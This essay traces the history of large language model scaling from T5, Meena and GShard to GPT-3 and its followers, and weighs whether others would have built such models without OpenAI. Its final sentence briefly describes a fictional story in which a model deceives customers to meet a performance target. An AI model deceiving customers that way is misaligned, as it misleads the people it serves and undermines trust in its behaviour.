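Google's T5 grew out of a survey by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, which compared ways of training a model on plain text and then adapting it to particular tasks. They gave every task the same form, with text as both input and output. An input for translation, for example, began with an instruction to translate English to German. They then applied their findings to models of up to 11 billion parameters, and released the models, the code and 750 gigabytes of cleaned web text.

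T5 owed less to GPT-2 than Megatron-LM did. Raffel and colleagues cite eight works as evidence that larger networks and datasets help. GPT-2 is one of them, but the first on the list is Baidu's 2017 study of scaling. Baidu's findings also reached OpenAI's competitors through people who had worked on that study. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou had since moved to Google and worked on T5, and Mostofa Patwary worked on Megatron-LM.

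Meena came from research on chatbots. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether making a single network bigger would be enough for it to hold a good conversation, or whether it would also need other components, such as hand-written rules. They trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Human raters then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 72% on the two measures, and 79% with some filtering and tuning. Two well-known older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%, and people scored 86%.

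The team also compared many versions of Meena and found that perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in these scores. They suggested that a chatbot could reach the human score if its perplexity fell far enough. OpenAI's scaling laws, published the same month, predicted only loss. Google had evidence that a lower loss made a model more useful, at least for conversation.

Meena took more computation to train than some larger models. Google trained it for 30 days on 1,024 of its TPU chips, going through the training text 164 times. Google measured the total at 1.12 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times as much as T5 and 14 times as much as Megatron-LM, both of which were larger. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a survey for Epoch AI, also puts Meena above 10²³. It counts only two models from 2020 above that threshold, although a summary at the top of the same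 article gives 11. Epoch AI treats even its confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, so Google's own measurement is more reliable.

Google trained Meena, a small network, to be very good at conversation. With the same number of operations, it could have trained a network of about 62 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 was trained on. At the speed Google reached with Meena, the same chips could have done all of GPT-3's computation in 12 weeks.

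Rahman and colleagues call Meena "GPT-inspired", which seems too strong. Adiwardana and colleagues, who built Meena, mention GPT-2 mainly to compare its size and training data with Meena's. They place their work in a line of research that includes a 2015 chatbot by Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Le also worked on Meena.

In April 2020, Facebook published a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which uses Meena as a main point of comparison. A smaller version of the chatbot roughly copied Meena's layout, according to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022).

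### Microsoft's small gain and OpenAI's large bet

Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model followed Nvidia's closely. *Turing-NLG* explains that the team used Nvidia's software, settings, training schedule and type of data so people could compare the two models fairly. Microsoft added its own software, DeepSpeed, which cut the number of GPUs needed from 1,024 to 256. Microsoft hoped to use the model to summarise documents and emails, answer questions and help people write in Office.

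Microsoft noticed that larger models needed fewer examples to learn a task. After training on a few thousand question-and-answer examples, its Turing-NLG model did better than an older system trained on several passes through the full set of up to 100,000. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a model to learn a task from 10 to 100 examples placed in its input, with no extra training. This had worked badly with GPT-2, which got only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. They thought the ability might improve with scale, and trained eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters to find out.

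Nvidia's model got 66.5% right on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must guess the last word of a passage. Turing-NLG, twice as large, got 68.0%. Critics cited this small gain to argue that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76.2% without examples in the prompt and 86.4% with them.

Small experiments could easily have misled another laboratory, because putting examples in the input lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's smallest model on LAMBADA by almost 20%, while it raised GPT-3's by 10%. But the effect did not require a model as large as GPT-3. When given examples, OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter version beat Turing-NLG's published score, and it took less compute to train than Megatron-LM. Nvidia and Microsoft might have found the same ability in their existing models if they had tested them this way.

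Given examples in its input, GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while a version of T5 trained specially for such questions scored 36.6%. GPT-3 led on TriviaQA, another such test, by 71.2% to 60.5%.

GPT-3 was a bigger jump in scale than the models before it. Turing-NLG had about twice as many parameters as Nvidia's model and took about twice as much compute to train. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG and took about 20 times as much compute. Training it cost so much that OpenAI could not afford to repeat the run after finding a bug that had left some test questions in the training text.

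### Why GShard was smaller than it looked

A month after GPT-3 was published, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a Google translation model with more than three times as many parameters, trained in four days. Google had run the model in April, before GPT-3 was published, so it cannot have been a response.

GShard is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a small part of itself for each token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately after attention has gathered information from the rest of the text. Lepikhin and colleagues replaced this network in every second layer with many such networks, called experts. A small additional network, the gate, scores each expert for the current token and sends the token to at most two of them. The layer's output is the average of their results, weighted by the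 scores.

Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly changes the number of operations for each token. But the gate may keep sending tokens to the same few experts, leaving the others untrained and most of the chips idle. To prevent this, the Google team limited how many tokens each expert could take from a batch and added a penalty to the loss when the gate spread the tokens unevenly.

GShard's 600-billion-parameter translation model uses only 0.25% of its parameters for any one token, or about 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. Training it took about 4% as many operations as training GPT-3. The team also trained an ordinary translation model with 2.3 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. It took six weeks on the same number of chips, more than ten times as long as the larger model, and its translations were worse.

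Lepikhin and colleagues called scaling a "sure-fire approach" to better models and complained mainly about its cost. After GPT-3 came out, Google kept looking for ways to add parameters with less compute. In October 2020 it ran Switch Transformer, another mixture of experts, which had 1.5 trillion parameters but used only about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

### Google kept its chatbot private

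Google did not let the public use Meena. VentureBeat reported in February 2020 that the company had shown it only in private demonstrations, as Microsoft was then doing with Turing-NLG. Google did not publish the code either, and *A Roadmap for Big Model* criticizes the fact that no other group could reproduce the results. In its announcement, Google said that it was not offering a public demonstration because safety and bias were difficult to deal with, and that it might later share the model with researchers.

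The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the chatbot's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a wider release. (The Meena paper lists De Freitas as Daniel Adiwardana, and Shazeer also worked on T5 and GShard.) The newspaper said executives refused several times, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

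These accounts explain why outsiders could not use Meena, but not why Google had not already trained a general model as large as GPT-3, which it could have done without releasing it. Google did continue to scale up its chatbots. Meena's successor, LaMDA, which it demonstrated in May 2021, had 137 billion parameters. Google's projects before May 2020 suggest a simpler explanation. Its researchers were using large models to improve translation, conversation and the methods for adapting models to tasks, and none of their published projects set out to test what a much larger general model could do from examples alone.

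### Two years of followers

| Model | Announced | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | What the developers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (Huawei) | Apr 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | — | — | A large model for Chinese |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | May 2021 | 12 | 82 billion* | 300 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ | A Korean version of GPT-3 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | Aug 2021 | 14 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | A commercial alternative to GPT-3 |
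| Megatron-Turing (Nvidia and Microsoft) | Oct 2021 | 16 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | To continue the trend towards larger models |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 18 (trained after 7) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | To study the effects of scale |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu) | Dec 2021 | 19 | 260 billion | — | — | To scale up Baidu's existing model |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 22 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | To study how scale affects learning from examples |

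*Naver announced a version with 204 billion parameters, but the paper it published that September describes one with 82 billion.

The compute figures again come from the six-operation rule. By this measure, Jurassic-1 was the first publicly announced model to match GPT-3's compute, 14 months after GPT-3. PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3.

Most of these teams acknowledged OpenAI's influence. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explain in *PanGu-α* that OpenAI gave only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English, so they wanted to build a comparable model for Chinese. They chose their model's basic design partly because of GPT-3, and followed OpenAI's method of training a small program to pick out good web pages. Naver's researchers called HyperCLOVA a Korean variant of GPT-3. Baidu's researchers cited GPT-3 as proof that enlarging language models was worthwhile, although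 Baidu had published its own evidence for scaling in 2017.

Huawei relied less on outside equipment. Less than a year after GPT-3, it trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its own Ascend chips, using its own software. But Zeng and colleagues tested how well the model learned from a few examples only in versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, so their results do not show that the largest version matched GPT-3. Because they reported so little about what the largest version could do, its parameter count is especially weak evidence of success.

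Megatron-Turing combined Nvidia's software from 2019 with Microsoft's from 2020, continuing work on larger models that both companies had begun before GPT-3 appeared. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) presents it as a continuation of the trend towards larger models, encouraged by the improvements that size had already brought. The two companies might well have gone on to larger models without GPT-3. But their earlier work began with a copy of GPT-2, so it does not show what they would have done without OpenAI.

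DeepMind's Gopher is harder to classify because the dates don't show whether work on it began before or after GPT-3 came out in May 2020. DeepMind published *Scaling Language Models* in December 2021, but had trained the model a year earlier, only seven months after GPT-3's release. That left little time to collect the data, write the software and complete the run, so DeepMind may have begun some of the work before GPT-3 came out. It may also have moved very fast once it saw OpenAI's results.

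DeepMind seems to have held back its results partly to understand the model's risks before others learned how to build one. Anyone following public announcements in early 2021 would have thought OpenAI was further ahead than it was. Rahman and colleagues warn that laboratories may have built other large models without announcing them, and that nobody outside those laboratories knows how many.

### Months to copy, months to discover

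Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers. Free software and the publicity around GPT-3 helped them move faster. According to the summary from Rethink Priorities, which published the study, the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3 was OPT-175B. Meta released it in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, although it could have afforded the computing power much earlier.

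The shorter lags show how quickly a well-funded company could follow once OpenAI had published a result worth copying. Brown and colleagues had described the dimensions, batch sizes and learning rates of all eight networks, as well as the mixture of training text. A company using these details still had to find the chips and make the software work, but it no longer had to decide whether the idea was promising. A project's start in 2021 is therefore weak evidence of when the same company would have started without GPT-3.

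Google's work on T5, Meena and GShard is the best evidence that others were building large language models independently of OpenAI. All three teams believed that larger models would be better, and none was copying a GPT model. By January 2020 Google had also spent more computation on a language model than anyone else had reported. Google was close to OpenAI in resources and in its confidence in size, but its models were less similar to GPT-3 in purpose. T5 needed special training for each task, Meena was a chatbot, and GShard could only translate.

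Developers behind the leaders now face much larger training runs, but still catch up quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. The larger figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions.

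## Would someone have scaled language models whoever led?

Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had all trained large language models before GPT-3 appeared, so it is tempting to conclude that one of them would soon have trained something like it. The case for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Chips became faster and text piled up online for reasons that had nothing to do with language models.
2. Several groups had published evidence that larger networks do better.
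3. Anyone who acted on the evidence could expect to make money.
4. More than one organisation had the chips, text, staff and money to act.

If all this is true, no single founder or laboratory was necessary, and another company would have built the first very large language model if OpenAI had not existed. But the argument doesn't establish when this would have happened, and each premise is more secure as a claim about what would have happened by 2030 than by 2021.

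### Chips, evidence, profit and means

Gamers paid for the first powerful GPUs, and people filled the web with text for their own purposes. After AlexNet, Nvidia and Google designed chips for neural networks in general, including the V100s on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. A world without OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have had the hardware for GPT-3 in 2020. It would probably not have had the hardware of 2026, because it was the success of large language models that led companies to spend enormous sums on AI infrastructure. The demand for electricity has also led to plans to build or restart nuclear power plants.

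The published evidence was good, but most readers did not act on it. Baidu reported power laws for language in 2017 and had plenty of GPUs and text, but it built very large models only after OpenAI did.

Companies had commercial reasons to build larger models, but only gradually. Google wanted better translation and Microsoft wanted better Office features, and either could easily justify a model twice as large. A model ten times as large with no product attached was harder to justify. *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (Jones, 2020), a post by a London machine-learning researcher, called GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value. If that is right, a company deciding in 2019 had no such value to point to. Jones also considered a reason for caution that remained after GPT-3, which was that the law gives trained models little protection, so competition could push profits towards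 zero if many companies built them. Jones thought this a minor worry because there was so much human work for the models to replace.

The premise about chips and money is the best supported of the four. A Google chatbot had taken over a third as much training compute as GPT-3, and Google's 2017 Go-playing program had taken half to two-thirds as much as GPT-3, depending on the estimate. But these facts also count against the conclusion, because if Google could have trained GPT-3 and did not, it must have lacked something other than chips and money.

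### A minority belief

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had the hardware, budgets and people but did not have "a vision". Branwen thought they lacked belief in the scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple networks will become broadly intelligent if people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data.

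On this account, Google Brain was too practical to spend millions on speculation, and built GShard largely because it expected to use something similar in Google Translate. DeepMind hoped to reach general intelligence by finding the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain part by part, and would pay for scale only once an algorithm had proved itself. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it could not win by DeepMind's method and had little to lose by betting on scale.

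Branwen's expectations show how easily an informed person could have given up on scaling too early. Branwen followed scaling research closely, but had taken the results of Meena, T5, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG as a sign that the gains were starting to shrink, and had thought further growth might be hard to justify by the time models reached 100 billion parameters.

Dario Amodei also remembers widespread doubt that more computation and data would make simple algorithms better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he could not overemphasise "how unlikely it seemed at the time". He counted himself and his future co-founders among the first to recognise that it would happen.

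Amodei had an interest in remembering it that way. The interviewer had asked why he left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and the founders look more impressive if few others saw what they saw. But Branwen described the same scepticism in 2020, while it was happening. Amodei also mentioned that the models on which his group first measured the trends cost only $1,000 to $10,000 to train, which makes the insight look less exclusive, since an academic grant could cover roughly that much.

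People who built large models, including Google's GShard team, mostly agreed that a larger model would do better at the task it was trained for. Far fewer expected that predicting text at a large enough scale would produce abilities nobody had trained for. A company that held only the first belief would enlarge its translation system or chatbot year by year. Spending millions on a general model with no product in mind required at least a strong suspicion that the second was true.

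Branwen's description of the rivals was soon out of date. In October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper appeared, Branwen noted that nobody else had announced a model even larger than Turing-NLG, apart from mixtures of experts such as GShard. DeepMind trained Gopher about two months later. By May 2022, Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that both Google laboratories were prioritising scaling, although most researchers still had no interest in it and many were hostile.

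Within a year or two, a convincing demonstration changed the minds of the people who controlled the funding. It is much less clear how long they would have waited for a demonstration if OpenAI had not provided one.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

The history of invention suggests that if one person doesn't invent something, someone else usually will. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to Heleo, they thought further research could extend the list considerably. A 1924 review called *Social Change* summarised Ogburn's theory that a culture supplies the materials and concepts inventors draw on, making inventions possible "and in fact inevitable".

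The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases of simultaneous discovery by 1961. He observed that people, including lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists, had repeatedly discovered simultaneous discovery itself (Merton, 1963). *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) gives more recent examples, such as the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. (Roughly) Daily (2025) introduces Potter's work by saying that many heroic inventors were really the winners of close races.

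Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains, he held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. The example supports Merton's point, but it also shows that rediscovery can take decades. Cavendish had found what is now called Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

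The legal scholar Mark Lemley applies the idea to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or an error in an experiment. OpenAI trained GPT-3 deliberately, so on Lemley's account a rival should have been close behind.

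Lists of famous cases cannot show how often this happens, because nobody compiles the inventions that had only one inventor. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers attempts to measure the rate:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.
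- In structural biology, teams normally deposit their model of a protein in a shared database before they publish. These records show that 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
- The American patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. It granted about 6.3 million patents from roughly the same period, so the rate was at most 0.02%.

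The review then estimates that if a discoverer drops out and somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has published it after 20 years. These odds would seriously weaken the view that GPT-3 was inevitable if GPT-3 were a typical idea, but important ideas attract more people. According to the review's subtitle, independent discovery is relatively common for ideas "we know will be big". However, the number of rivals working on an idea depends on what they think of it beforehand, and few people knew in 2019 that large language models would be big.

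Wars and closed borders offer a better test, because they stop one group from hearing about another's discoveries. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed separate specialities over decades. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. After the Iron Curtain fell, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

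Barnett and colleagues argue for technological inevitability by comparing societies that developed in isolation. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact before the 1500s, but both had irrigation, street grids, currency and a concept of zero. This is good evidence that societies with similar problems end up with similar technologies, but poor evidence about when they do, since people in Mesopotamia were writing more than 2,000 years before people in Mesoamerica.

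They add a condition that weakens their argument about language models. They think a technology is almost impossible to hold back when it quickly gives its users a large advantage they cannot get another way. They say nobody has cloned humans because the benefits would come slowly, and that one generation without cloning proves little. By the same reasoning, any technology without an obvious quick benefit might wait a generation, and most executives saw no such benefit in a general language model before GPT-3. The three writers founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Such a company benefits if recruits believe the technology is coming anyway.

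Scaling laws fit the pattern of simultaneous discovery well. A university group and OpenAI arrived at similar formulas within months of each other, after related work at Baidu. As far as outsiders know, no one else was building a model comparable to GPT-3 in May 2020, probably because of the cost. Researchers could measure a power law on a modest budget, whereas Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computation and perhaps $10 million more for labour. When only a few organisations can afford a project, two of them are less likely to attempt it at the same time.

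The jet engine is a better comparison than the telephone because, like large language models, it needed engineers and a backer. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first engines about a month apart in 1937. Whittle had applied for his patent in 1930 and then spent years looking for money. Since two people were developing it independently, the jet engine would very likely have arrived around 1940 even without one of them. If Whittle had found an investor sooner, it might have arrived several years earlier.

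### Five doubters or one?

Five companies with enough money count as five separate chances only if they decide independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 10% chance per year of trying to train a model like GPT-3. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them tries in three years is 0.9^15, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one tries is about 79%.

Now suppose all five share one doubt and will either overcome it together or not at all. The chance of an attempt within three years is then the same as for a single company, only 27% (1 − 0.9³).

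Real companies fall somewhere in between. For example, each company might have an 18% chance per year if the mood of the whole field is favourable and a 2% chance if it is unfavourable. If the two moods are equally likely, the average is still 10%.

| Years | Five independent companies | All five act as one | Shared mood, otherwise independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 79% | 27% | 61% |
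| 5 | 93% | 41% | 69% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 65% | 82% |

Even five companies that act as one would have an 88% chance of trying to scale language models within 20 years. Whether companies share doubts therefore matters little to the claim that large language models were bound to come by 2040, but a lot to a prediction for 2023.

The leading laboratories may well have shared some of the same doubts, since they read the same papers, attended the same conferences and hired one another's staff. But staff who changed companies also spread confidence, as when researchers from Baidu's scaling study joined Google and Nvidia. The companies' interests differed too, since Nvidia could profit from large models through chip sales even if the models earned nothing.

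GPT-3 then removed the doubt for all of them at once. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on a similar case, the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the one secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built, since scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it.

### How long would the delay have been?

People on LessWrong have estimated the delay at anywhere from six months to more than a decade, partly because they are imagining different people absent and measuring the delay to different achievements.

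| Who or what is missing | What arrives late | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and any direct replacement | AI progress in general, as of 2025 | 6–12 months |
| DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and early warnings about AI | A model with the training compute of GPT-3.5, released in 2022 | About 3 years |
| OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and on training with human feedback | Something like ChatGPT | 3–7 years |
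| The rationalist community's influence | AI as capable as people in general | Under 4 years, or about 5, depending on the commenter |

The shortest estimate comes from a commenter who thought the idea of thinking machines was already widespread. Programmers had grown up with robots in science fiction, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and well-known writers were forecasting when machines would match people. Yudkowsky had helped founders meet funders, but the commenter thought others would have arranged similar deals a little later.

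The commenter was replying to a short story, posted in 2025, about a world in which nobody took general AI seriously and companies discovered the value of scale years later. The story's author answered that people who make such claims assume technology is predetermined. He or she questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field, and pointed out that investors had neglected solar power for a couple of decades. Both companies did train language models with billions of parameters before GPT-3, which makes the short estimate more plausible, although Microsoft had followed Nvidia, and Nvidia had followed GPT-2.

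The person who guessed three to seven years admitted it was a rough estimate. They reasoned that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bets and even fewer would have tried. Another commenter thought Google was only about six months from releasing its own chatbot when ChatGPT came out in 2022. The two estimates aren't comparable, because Google had by then spent two years responding to GPT-3.

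Estimates of how much the community sped up AI vary most in the discussion about closing LessWrong's Lightcone offices. One participant had understood others to mean a speed-up of 10 to 40 years. Another gave only a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. A third argued that even if the community had given AI research a ten-year head start, a world without the community would reach human-level AI less than four years after ours, because cheaper chips would let researchers there move faster.

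Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of the largest systems doubled every 9.9 months. If other companies had kept enlarging their models at that rate, a series starting from Turing-NLG, which took about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute, would have reached GPT-3's level in the summer of 2023. A series starting from Meena would have reached it in the spring of 2021. These dates imply a delay of between one year and a little over three. This rough estimate assumes that somebody would have used the compute for a general model rather than for another chatbot or translator, and the trend itself includes systems that OpenAI built or inspired.

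Waiting for cheaper chips would have taken longer. Jones's figure for computation is $5 million, so if no company had been willing to risk more than $500,000 on an unproven idea, the price would have had to fall tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year in recent years. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes almost six years, though better training methods would shorten the wait.

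In 1998, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec based a forecast on falling computer prices. He expected that nobody would let AI researchers use the best supercomputers, so they would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was powerful enough. He thought such machines would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Branwen presents the forecast as a success. AlexNet fits it, since its two graphics cards cost about $1,000, but GPT-3 does not, because OpenAI spent thousands of times as much to build it in 2020, far more than Moravec had expected anyone to spend on AI.

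It seems most reasonable to estimate that a model like GPT-3 would have arrived one to five years later if OpenAI had not existed. The delay would have been closer to one year if Google had taken an interest in general models soon after Meena, and closer to five if every large company had waited until the experiment was cheap.

### Can a late start be made up?

A three-year delay in GPT-3 would not necessarily have delayed later systems by three years. Suppose GPT-3 appears in 2020 and a more advanced system follows in 2030. If the later system depends only on how much computation people can afford, and chips improve at a fixed rate, it would still appear in 2030 even if nobody trained a model like GPT-3 until 2023. Developers would need seven years instead of ten, because the chips for each step would already be cheap when they reached it. But if the system requires ten discoveries, each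 of which takes a year and builds on the one before, starting in 2023 would delay it until 2033.

Jones worried about an overhang in computation, which the post defines as a period when people can already build a transformative AI system but have not realised it. When someone finally tries, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. They could easily afford a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, which might cost $1 billion, and Jones expected projects of that size within months.

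The much larger projects that Jones's post had predicted did not come. Google's PaLM, released 22 months after GPT-3, used about eight times as much computation. Nine months after the post, Jones called it "pretty shrill" and said that convincing people with large budgets was apparently much harder than expected. This counts against the argument from preconditions, because by then the companies had money, published evidence and a working example. The companies may have been reluctant, but hardware limits could also explain why they didn't build larger models. Jones had warned that several such projects at once could exhaust Nvidia's supply of chips, and that linking hundreds of thousands of them would be a new kind of problem.

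*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says that delays due to individuals or a weak economy can be made up later as long as hardware keeps improving. But much of the recent improvement came from companies buying chips for AI. In the 2025 story, the slower world catches up by about 2028, but it needs a better supply of chips to do so. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced circuits, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others for reasons unconnected with AI. Without similar luck, a world that started late would probably also have fewer and slower chips.

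Progress has depended on both money and ideas. In the CFR interview, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, while the amount companies were willing to spend was rising about tenfold. Together these make a 40-fold annual gain, about three-fifths of it from spending on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's estimate of spending growth, 3.5-fold a year, would make the two contributions roughly equal. A rich latecomer can match the spending within a few years, but it can't buy methods that nobody has discovered, and researchers found many of the better methods by experimenting with large models.

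The same distinction matters to people who wish AI had come later. One LessWrong commenter thought that progress depends mostly on ideas, so OpenAI had used up three to seven years that researchers could have spent on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Another replied that most alignment research done before language models existed was a dead end, and that more years of it would have helped little. Early language models clearly benefit alignment researchers if computation determines when the most powerful systems arrive, because the researchers get more time to study language models, but if ideas determine the date, an early start also brings the dangerous systems forward.

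### Did the rationalist community speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka's claim that his community had a large effect on AI timelines is compatible with the argument from preconditions. Cheap parallel chips, plentiful text and published scaling results make it very likely that someone would have trained large language models by 2030, but the date is still uncertain by several years. Most people in the Lightcone discussion were arguing about an effect of that size.

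The community's influence on GPT-3 was fairly indirect. Its best-documented help went to DeepMind, which by Branwen's account did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. But Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 helped prompt Elon Musk and Sam Altman to found OpenAI the next year, partly as a counterweight to Google. Ilya Sutskever had been one of the firmest believers in scale since before AlexNet. A participant in the Lightcone discussion named him, Hinton and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among those who would have worked on AI without LessWrong. They probably would have, but Sutskever also needed an employer willing to pay for GPT-3. The community deserves credit or blame for the speed-up only to the extent that, without it, OpenAI would not have existed or would have found money and confidence later.

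The preconditions have hardly any bearing on who led or what they wanted. With the same chips and text, the first very large language model could have been part of a translation service at Google or an office assistant at Microsoft. *Water Above the Ocean* replies to Barnett and colleagues and shares much of their determinism, but criticizes them for offering no evidence for their belief that a highly automated world will be good. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others. Like Barnett and colleagues, he co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, so both sides have a stake in the debate.

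In the 2025 story, the community's absence changes the companies' aims more than the technology they eventually build. Businesses still discover that scaling works, but a few years later, and their models still become very powerful. But nobody there thinks of a language model as a step towards general intelligence, so when a model deceives customers to meet a performance target, engineers treat the deception as an ordinary bug.
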